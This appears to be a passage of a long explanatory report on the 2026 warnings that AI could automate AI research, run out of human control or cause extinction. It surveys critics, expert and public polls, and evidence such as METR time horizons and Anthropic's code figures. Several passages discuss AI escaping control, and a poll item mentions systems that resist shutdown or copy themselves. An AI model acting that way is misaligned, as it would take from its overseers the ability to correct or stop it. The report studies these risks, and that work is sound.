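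The post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Cal Newport uses the term "doom trolling" for companies' warnings that their own products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity. Newport argues that any reasonable ethics would require a company that believed such a warning to stop work at once, so a company that carries on is either insincere or acting very wrongly.

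Anthropic's staff reply that stopping would only leave the field to others. Samuel Marks, who works on AI oversight there, wrote in September that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. This candid answer makes the company's behaviour consistent with sincere fear, but any company in a race can give the same kind of reason.

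Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the AI industry who writes for Tech Policy Press, questions the timing. In November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, the evaluation group METR reported that progress in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic had commissioned the report, and it removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that competitors might copy its methods. Salvaggio has no obvious financial stake in the answer, though professional critics also have reputations to protect. The complaint about missing evidence is strong whatever anyone's motives, because outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case for claim 2.

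The advertising theory fits some of the warnings much better than others. Investors like to hear that AI can build AI. When Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that the company's largest models could already train smaller ones, Wall Street saw a way to cut enormous costs, according to a Business Insider report that Dnes.bg summarised. But investors dislike being told that the product may kill them, and they were baffled that Anthropic's employees would say so just before what might be the largest share sale in history. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, called the fears complete nonsense. Gerstner has an interest in the matter, since fear of AI could bring rules that make those investments less valuable. AI-related shares did fall around the world on 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. So a company has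 a commercial motive to exaggerate claims 1 and 2, but one that wants to sell shares has little reason to make up claim 5.

The Business Insider report also offers an explanation in which the researchers are sincere. AI researchers mostly come from universities and want to do good, so a company that promised only to make them rich would struggle to hire them. It recruits more easily by telling them that the technology is dangerous and that they are needed to make it safe. Those who find this convincing take the job, and believing it also eases any guilt about their pay. They then issue alarming forecasts that they sincerely believe. If this is right, a researcher's honesty is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the companies have been hiring people who were inclined to worry.

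The writer Eoin Higgins thinks the worriers are irrational. In *Hyster-AI*, Higgins (2026) defines "doomers" as people who fear AI's capabilities "past the point of rational fear", and says that fears of AI spiralling out of human control have no basis in reality. This denies claims 4 and 5, though Higgins grants that recursive self-improvement is concerning on its face. Higgins publishes a newsletter and, like any newsletter writer, has an interest in attracting subscribers. The charge of panic is hard to combine with Newport's charge of salesmanship, because people in a panic believe what they are saying and salesmen may not. Both charges could be true of different people at the same company, but a critic can't consistently make both against one person.

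President Trump went further than any of them. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on 14 September, dismissing the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). In another post that day he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump had a stake in the AI boom himself. He had launched Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build AI infrastructure, and had personally spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies that stood to benefit, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed that people were too worried. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies buy, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

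Trump's question weakens the theory that the warnings are advertising. He was pointing out that the warnings could ruin the companies, and people usually find a statement more believable when it harms the person making it. To call the warnings a hoax anyway, Trump had to find another motive for them, and he suggested that they served political opponents and China.

A simpler explanation is that some kinds of regulation help established companies. Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance told reporters it felt "a bit weird" to have AI companies begging the government to regulate them. Suppose that a licence to train large models cost $50 million a year. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily pay it, but for a start-up with $100 million in the bank, the licence alone would use up the money in two years. A speed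 limit on the most capable models, by contrast, would restrict the leading companies first, though a company in the lead might still welcome a rule that stopped its closest rivals from catching up.

The suspicion grows when a company's proposals seem too small for the danger it describes. Shakeel Hashim made this complaint about an earlier round of Amodei's warnings in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Hashim took the danger seriously, and worried that timid proposals made Amodei easy to dismiss as one more executive trying to shape regulation in his own favour. One would expect timid proposals from a company that does not believe its warnings, but also from one that believes them and wants to stay in business, so they do little to settle which kind of company Anthropic is.

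### The harms that are already here

A critic can object to the attention the warnings receive without disputing any of the five claims. Legislators, regulators and journalists have limited time, so focusing on a catastrophe that may never happen leaves them less for deepfakes, lost jobs, biased decisions or the effects of chatbots on children. Brookings made a version of this argument in 2025.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argues that the catastrophe is imaginary. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he likens extinction by AI to an alien landing and calls it "a made-up risk" that films and science fiction popularised. He contrasts it with biological and nuclear war, which we understand and which are already possible. He still takes the technology seriously, and has suggested that AI may already match general human intelligence.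 His argument about films is weak. It may explain why the idea spread, but fiction also described submarines and moon landings before they were real.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that people are bad at predicting which harms a technology will cause. Many commentators expected AI to manipulate elections, and it largely did not. Few expected chatbots to flatter some users into delusions, or so many people to take up AI companions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should aim for resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, rather than stake everything on preventing one. They say drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, by aggravating familiar problems such as inequality. They returned to this in a May 2026 essay on the downsides of extraordinary government intervention.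 The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes them as saying that "getting our policy act together" is hard but will also help with future technologies.

The record of surprises supports resilience, but it is only partly reassuring. If harms that nobody predicted can appear within a couple of years of a product's release, the fact that nobody can describe a future disaster in detail is no reason to think it unlikely.

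Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, shares the concern about drastic measures. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post on Hyperdimensional that gives only personal views, Ball compares fear of recursive self-improvement with the climate movement, which Ball says began with carbon emissions and came to treat energy use itself as suspect. Fear of a runaway process might similarly lead governments to restrict any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice, or to ban progress in fields such as medicine. Ball still wants laws to keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop AI. OpenAI would benefit from the freedom Ball defends, but Ball's position does distinguish the warnings that justify new law from those that may not.

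Legal scholars have taken up the distinction between present and future harms. A review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work in Jotwell, a journal in which academics recommend recent scholarship, stresses that their argument does not extend to laws against misinformation, deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage. Some critics of those present harms still dislike the word "normal". The education writer Audrey Watters titled a November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters 2026). Teachers who hear that AI is normal may take it to mean that they should get used to it, although Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant the word that way.

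How much present and catastrophic harms compete for attention depends on the measure. A legislature that will pass only one AI bill a year has to choose between banning deepfakes and limiting automated research. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would help with both. Dismissing warnings of catastrophe also doesn't guarantee that present harms will get attention. On the day Trump called the warnings a hoax, he also wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. A month earlier, according to The New Republic, he had called opponents of data centres "backwards and poor".

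### Two technical objections

Some sceptics deny claim 1 in any sense that matters, because they think AI lacks research judgement. Developers train models heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and the models have become very good at them. Research also requires choosing a question worth asking, deciding what evidence would answer it, and recognising when an approach has failed. A computer can't check these decisions, so progress on tasks it can check may not carry over to them. Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model will tend to produce the same ideas, so a research staff of these copies may keep going over the same ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet, partly because of an experiment that Kapoor and others ran with research agents.

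Others accept that AI may come to do all of the research, but deny claim 3 because they expect diminishing returns to stall the process. The futurist Ramez Naam, normally an optimist about technology, argues this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Naam says that AI already helps to improve AI, but that the feedback would have to be several times stronger than it now appears before it could sustain itself, let alone accelerate. Naam still expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology has, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

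## What experts and the public say when asked

Surveys show widespread public concern about AI, which does not fit the common picture of worried experts facing a sceptical public. In September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. AI researchers are divided, and as a group they have tended to view AI more favourably than the public does. Within each group, answers also vary widely between similar-looking questions, so the wording matters as much as the percentages.

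### Interviews about automated AI research

The most detailed study of what experts think about automating AI R&D is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics (including five PhD students), and five came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

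We can't infer from this that 80 per cent of AI researchers agree, because 157 of the 182 people the team invited did not take part. Depending on what those 157 think, the share of invited people who hold the view could be anywhere from 11 to 97 per cent.

The participants were also recruited in ways that probably favoured people who take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops on subjects such as models that improve themselves without human supervision, and the remaining ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team tried to compensate by approaching published critics and asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. That should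 have brought in some people who reject the idea, but few who have never thought about it. One PhD student told the interviewers that most AI researchers have probably never considered it.

The interview may have pushed people in the same direction. The questions about risk came towards the end, after participants had discussed how AI might automate research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what they made of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a year. People who have just spent half an hour discussing one danger may well rank it higher than usual. The interviewers also defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Today's coding agents already meet that definition, so some participants may have been worrying about much more modest systems than others. The team used Claude, Anthropic's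 own model, to sort people into the categories behind the paper's charts. One author did the rest of the classification, and nobody repeated it to check the results.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Sixteen of the 25 participants expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because computing power might run short. At least eleven of them must also have ranked automated research among the worst risks, since twenty participants did so. Eighteen thought automated research would amplify every other danger from AI, and seventeen feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Neither fear requires explosive growth, so researchers could be worried by claims 2 and 4 while doubting claim 3. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement at all.

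Most people at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path from today's systems to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues discussed recursive self-improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. But another student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

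The divide between company researchers and academics has exceptions. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a researcher at a frontier company thought the change would happen gradually rather than on a single day. The comparison is between seven current company researchers and nine academics, so two or three different volunteers could have changed the result. Participants from both groups disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

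### What thousands of researchers said in 2024

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), reports answers from 4,260 researchers. The team believes it is the largest survey of its kind. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI since 2020, and collected answers in June and July 2024. Their response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the answers they analysed came from only about 4 per cent of those who received an invitation. The team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

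These researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Eighty-seven per cent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 per cent. Over a third of the people in that survey thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain answered much like the rest. Researchers in companies were also more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if insiders were generally more frightened of it.

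The most widely quoted result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 per cent named an existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs. More people named hype (5.1 per cent) than existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

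The 3.4 per cent figure understates how common the concern was, because related answers went into separate categories. Another 4 per cent worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2 per cent about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 per cent about safety in general, and 1 per cent about people losing their ability to direct events. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall into several categories. When other concerns are grouped in the same way, nearly a quarter of the answers were about people misusing AI or relying on it too much, well ahead of loss of control.

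None of the survey's categories is about AI taking over AI research. That may be because automated research was a much more distant prospect in the summer of 2024 than it is now. The survey is good evidence of how researchers ranked their worries then, but not of what they think about the warnings of September 2026.

Some earlier surveys are even more dated. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question assumes researchers can foresee such things, and they note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce artificial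 general intelligence. Many experts fit neither the worried camp nor the enthusiastic one. In a third survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 per cent expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public.

### Open and direct questions

A researcher could have told AI Impacts in 2023 that the chance of extinction was 10 per cent and then, without changing their mind, written in 2024 that misinformation was the greatest worry. Misinformation was already happening, and the researcher may have thought it almost certain to get worse. Similarly, homeowners asked what worries them most about their house will probably mention the roof or the mortgage, and few will mention fire. But nearly all will say yes if asked whether a fire would be a serious danger, and most of them pay for insurance against it.

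The open question measures what comes to mind first, so it misses dangers that people consider serious but seldom think about. It also allows only one answer, which leaves out people's other worries. A direct question avoids these problems, but it suggests an idea to someone who may never have considered it, and agreeing is easy. Three per cent is therefore a bad estimate of how many researchers believe AI could cause extinction, while a high figure from a direct question would not show how many often worry about it.

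The same contrast appears within a single sample of the public. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above it. They may not have cared, as the title says, or they may not have expected it soon, seen nothing a politician could do about it, or given the answer without much thought. An opinion held that loosely is weak evidence of danger and may change quickly.

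Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports what voters said about AI in their own words. Ten per cent called it dangerous or said they were afraid, down from 16 per cent in 2023, and 1 per cent mentioned fears from science fiction. As with the researchers, someone could use an open question like this to argue that hardly anybody is worried, and a direct question to argue that nearly everybody is.

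### How many Americans see a danger

The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. It ran the poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after the warnings by Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 26 per cent saw a moderate risk, 20 per cent saw a significant risk, and 17 per cent chose the strongest answer. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Only 37 per cent chose an answer stronger than "moderate", so "terrified" is a strong word for the majority in Landymore's title.

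It isn't clear what the 17 per cent believe. Landymore describes them as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, while The Blaze says they believe it almost certainly *will*. Many sceptics would accept the first statement, but the second goes far beyond anything Hubinger has said.

Other pollsters asked about the same danger in different words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction. The two results are compatible because the first figure includes people who were only mildly concerned, while the second counts only those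 who saw a high risk.

| Poll | Strong answers only | Mild answers included |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | 37% (significant risk or higher) | 63% (at least moderate risk) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (at least somewhat concerned) |
| ABC and Post, reported by The Pulse of NH | 33% (high risk) | |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 27% (extinction likely) | |

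Between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans give a strong answer, and roughly another quarter to a third give a mild one. People who give a mild answer may not expect a disaster, since it is reasonable to be "somewhat concerned" about something with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Much of the worry is also about misuse and job losses rather than AI escaping control. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried that AI would harm people of its own accord, but even more worried about people misusing it. In the ABC and Post poll, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) than of extinction. Ron Theusch,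 a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, but said he did not know where it would all end.

### Slow down, pause or ban

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

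Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) found the most support, with just under two-thirds of adults backing an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

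The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) measured this effect within one sample of 1,007 likely voters in June. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's won 63 per cent support when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully cite the survey as showing that most voters would ban more powerful AI or that few would. In a second experiment, support for a ban on local data centres, worded identically both times, fell from 57 to 38 per cent when voters could instead choose data centres with safety rules.

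The institute got its highest figures when it asked voters whether they agreed with single statements. Eighty-four per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. This statement combines two claims and offers no opposing view, so the result probably exaggerates how many people are seriously worried. The forced-choice questions are better evidence, and in those voters still favoured regulation by wide margins, preferring mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8.

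Polls differ on which age group worries most about AI. In the institute's survey, 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. The October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and in the ABC and Post poll young people were more likely to call AI bad for society. The institute used volunteers from online panels, asked a different question and polled three or four months earlier, and any of these differences might explain the reversal. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust claims about particular groups that rest on one poll.

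### Four kinds of public scepticism

The public has a reputation for scepticism even though most people see some danger. One reason is that "scepticism" covers several attitudes, and only one of them is doubt about the danger itself.

Some people doubt that AI is accurate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier survey published in March, found that trust in AI remained low even as more Americans used it. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a fact may doubt that AI can do research, and may reject claim 1 for that reason. But such mistakes can also make people fear AI, particularly if companies and governments rely on it anyway. In the London survey, 4 per cent of researchers named errors and unreliability as their greatest worry.

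Doubt about AI's benefits is much more common. In the ABC and Post poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, though people split almost evenly on whether it was good for them personally. Only 11 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that it was having a positive effect on society. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 per cent in April 2025 to 64 per cent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Few of these people want to abolish the technology. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, almost half of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. Doubt about the benefits makes people more receptive to warnings, because they have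 less reason to object to slowing AI down.

Distrust of the companies is the most widespread opinion of all. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Unlike Newport, most of them do not dismiss those leaders' warnings. In the same sample 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 per cent of respondents held both opinions. They may reason that a company they don't trust is building something dangerous, in which case distrust adds to their fear. In the Politico poll 26 per cent said AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt, though some of them may still think AI is dangerous.

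People who doubt the danger itself made up 22 per cent of Politico's sample, counting those who saw a very small risk or none, and 25 per cent of Quinnipiac's. Politics makes some difference, though less than President Trump's posts about a hoax might suggest. About 60 per cent of his voters told Politico's pollsters that the risk was at least moderate, compared with about 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's. The ABC and Post poll in October found a wider gap on its stricter question, with 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. Republicans may have moved towards the president's position in the meantime, or the stricter wording may have revealed an existing difference.

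### Opinion on automated research itself

These polls cover claim 5 and, to some extent, claim 4, but pollsters seem not to have asked the public about automated AI research on its own. The closest question is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters. Sixty-two per cent strongly agreed, and 14 per cent somewhat agreed, that developers must not design AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. But the same statement also ruled out systems that copy themselves, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who objected to giving AI control of nuclear weapons had good reason to agree, whatever they thought about self-improvement. The word "autonomously" also limits the question to full recursive self-improvement, so a voter could approve of what companies do now and still agree with the statement.

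Direct evidence about experts is nearly as scarce. Besides their own interviews, Field and colleagues cite two recent interview studies on the automation of AI research, one with eight researchers and the other with five.

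## How much research AI systems can do now

Claims 1 and 2, that AI does a large part of AI research and that this speeds up progress, are the easiest of the five to test, because companies keep records of the work and outsiders can run experiments. The results seem to conflict. The best public models complete software tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and AI writes nearly all the code at Anthropic. But researchers who gave AI agents an open question to answer on their own have mostly been disappointed.

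### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what they can do, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

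METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do each task, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may succeed reliably at some 27-hour tasks and fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at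 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score. METR times people who know as little about the project as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. METR called any figure above 16 hours on its previous set of tasks unreliable, and one model's plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's November results come from new, harder tasks, but these still have answers that can be checked.

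In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that because of these faults, the results show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived, that few of them penalise mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. His conclusion goes too far, because a measure can exaggerate the level of an ability and still track its growth. If people who knew the projects well would need only a third of the recorded time, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to 9 hours, but it would still double every 3.6 months. The trend would mislead us only if AI were improving more slowly on messy, real work than on tidy tests.

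### The same agents on real work

The best evidence on that question comes from OpenAI's November report on how often agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. These agents therefore have an even chance of finishing tasks that would take a person perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure.

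Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below are OpenAI's, some as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Share that agents complete alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
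| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to stop delegating tasks the models can't do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, the futurist who expects diminishing returns to stall the process, prefers a stricter standard and calculates the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. That length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly from June to October than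 an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a serious objection to forecasts that simply extend the chart.

An agent with a low success rate can still save a lot of work if somebody checks its results. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task that it has a 46 per cent chance of completing, and spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves almost a third. If requesting and checking took an hour and a half, the average would be about 3.1 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. The time spent checking therefore matters about as much as the success rate, and it can be long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can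 contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code the company added in September. It also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

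The code figures are a poor measure of progress. If 45 times as much code meant 45 times as much research, Anthropic would be doing two years' worth of its old work every 16 days, and nobody there has suggested anything like that. Engineers used to write only the code they needed most, because writing it took so much work. Now they also ask AI for charts they will look at once and tools they may never use. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, made this point when the 90 per cent share was still a forecast, and guessed that such a share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

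Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a somewhat higher figure in a July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Kwa started from the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic had reported for the second quarter. In the simplest version of the model, coding makes up a share β of a researcher's work, and researchers go on dividing their time as they did before. Their total output then rises by a factor of

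U = 8^β.

In the model, researchers get twice as much done if coding is a third of their job, and 2.8 times as much if it is half. This accounts for extra code becoming less useful when everything else stays the same.

The simplest version also makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking about results. METR (2026) shows that this assumption makes little difference here, because the effect of changing it slightly is zero when code output rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which happens to be close to 8. With a 45-fold increase, a researcher whose job was one-third coding would get about 3.6 times as much done, but that result is much more sensitive to the assumption. Both estimates would be too high if agents write longer programs than people would for the same purpose. They also describe one researcher's output, and a company's models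 may not improve at the same rate.

The 26 per cent figure comes closer to what we want to know, but Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. A model could easily misjudge who led a piece of work, particularly when a person had the idea in a conversation and the agent wrote everything down. The work that AI led may also matter much less than its share suggests, since an afternoon spent choosing what to train can matter more than weeks of watching the training. Still, generous ratings alone would not explain a rise from under 1 per cent in six months unless the ratings had become far more generous during that time.

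Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, by stopping at difficult points in real research sessions and asking Claude what to do next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is some evidence that AI is improving at making research decisions as well as at writing code. But the test covered only single steps, and a research project can go wrong even when most of its steps look sensible.

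### Feeling faster

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, so asking researchers may not give a reliable answer. METR found this in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists for large open-source projects, which they had known for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that the programmers made these estimates before they knew whether AI would be allowed, so their hopes for it could not distort the comparison.

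The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of almost 40 per cent.

This result, which sceptics still cite, is out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which are many generations old, and they were working on code they knew extremely well, where outside help is least useful. METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited programmers the estimate was 4 per cent less, with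 a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

Neither estimate rules out zero, and both are probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who gain the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Some participants ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on any one task. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR as saying it would redesign the study for these reasons. Finding people who will work without AI for a fair test gets harder as AI improves.

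Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but respondents can again deceive themselves about how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR published a survey of technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two answers can differ because someone can finish three times as many tasks and find that the additional ones weren't worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because knowing about the 2025 trial made them more careful.

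The reported gains at Anthropic are much larger. Its staff put them at about fourfold in a spring survey. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not said what it asked or how long people spent answering. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting gains of about twelvefold by October, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before.

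### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR could compare such impressions with internal records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, records of how much code people merged, and internal surveys. They held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

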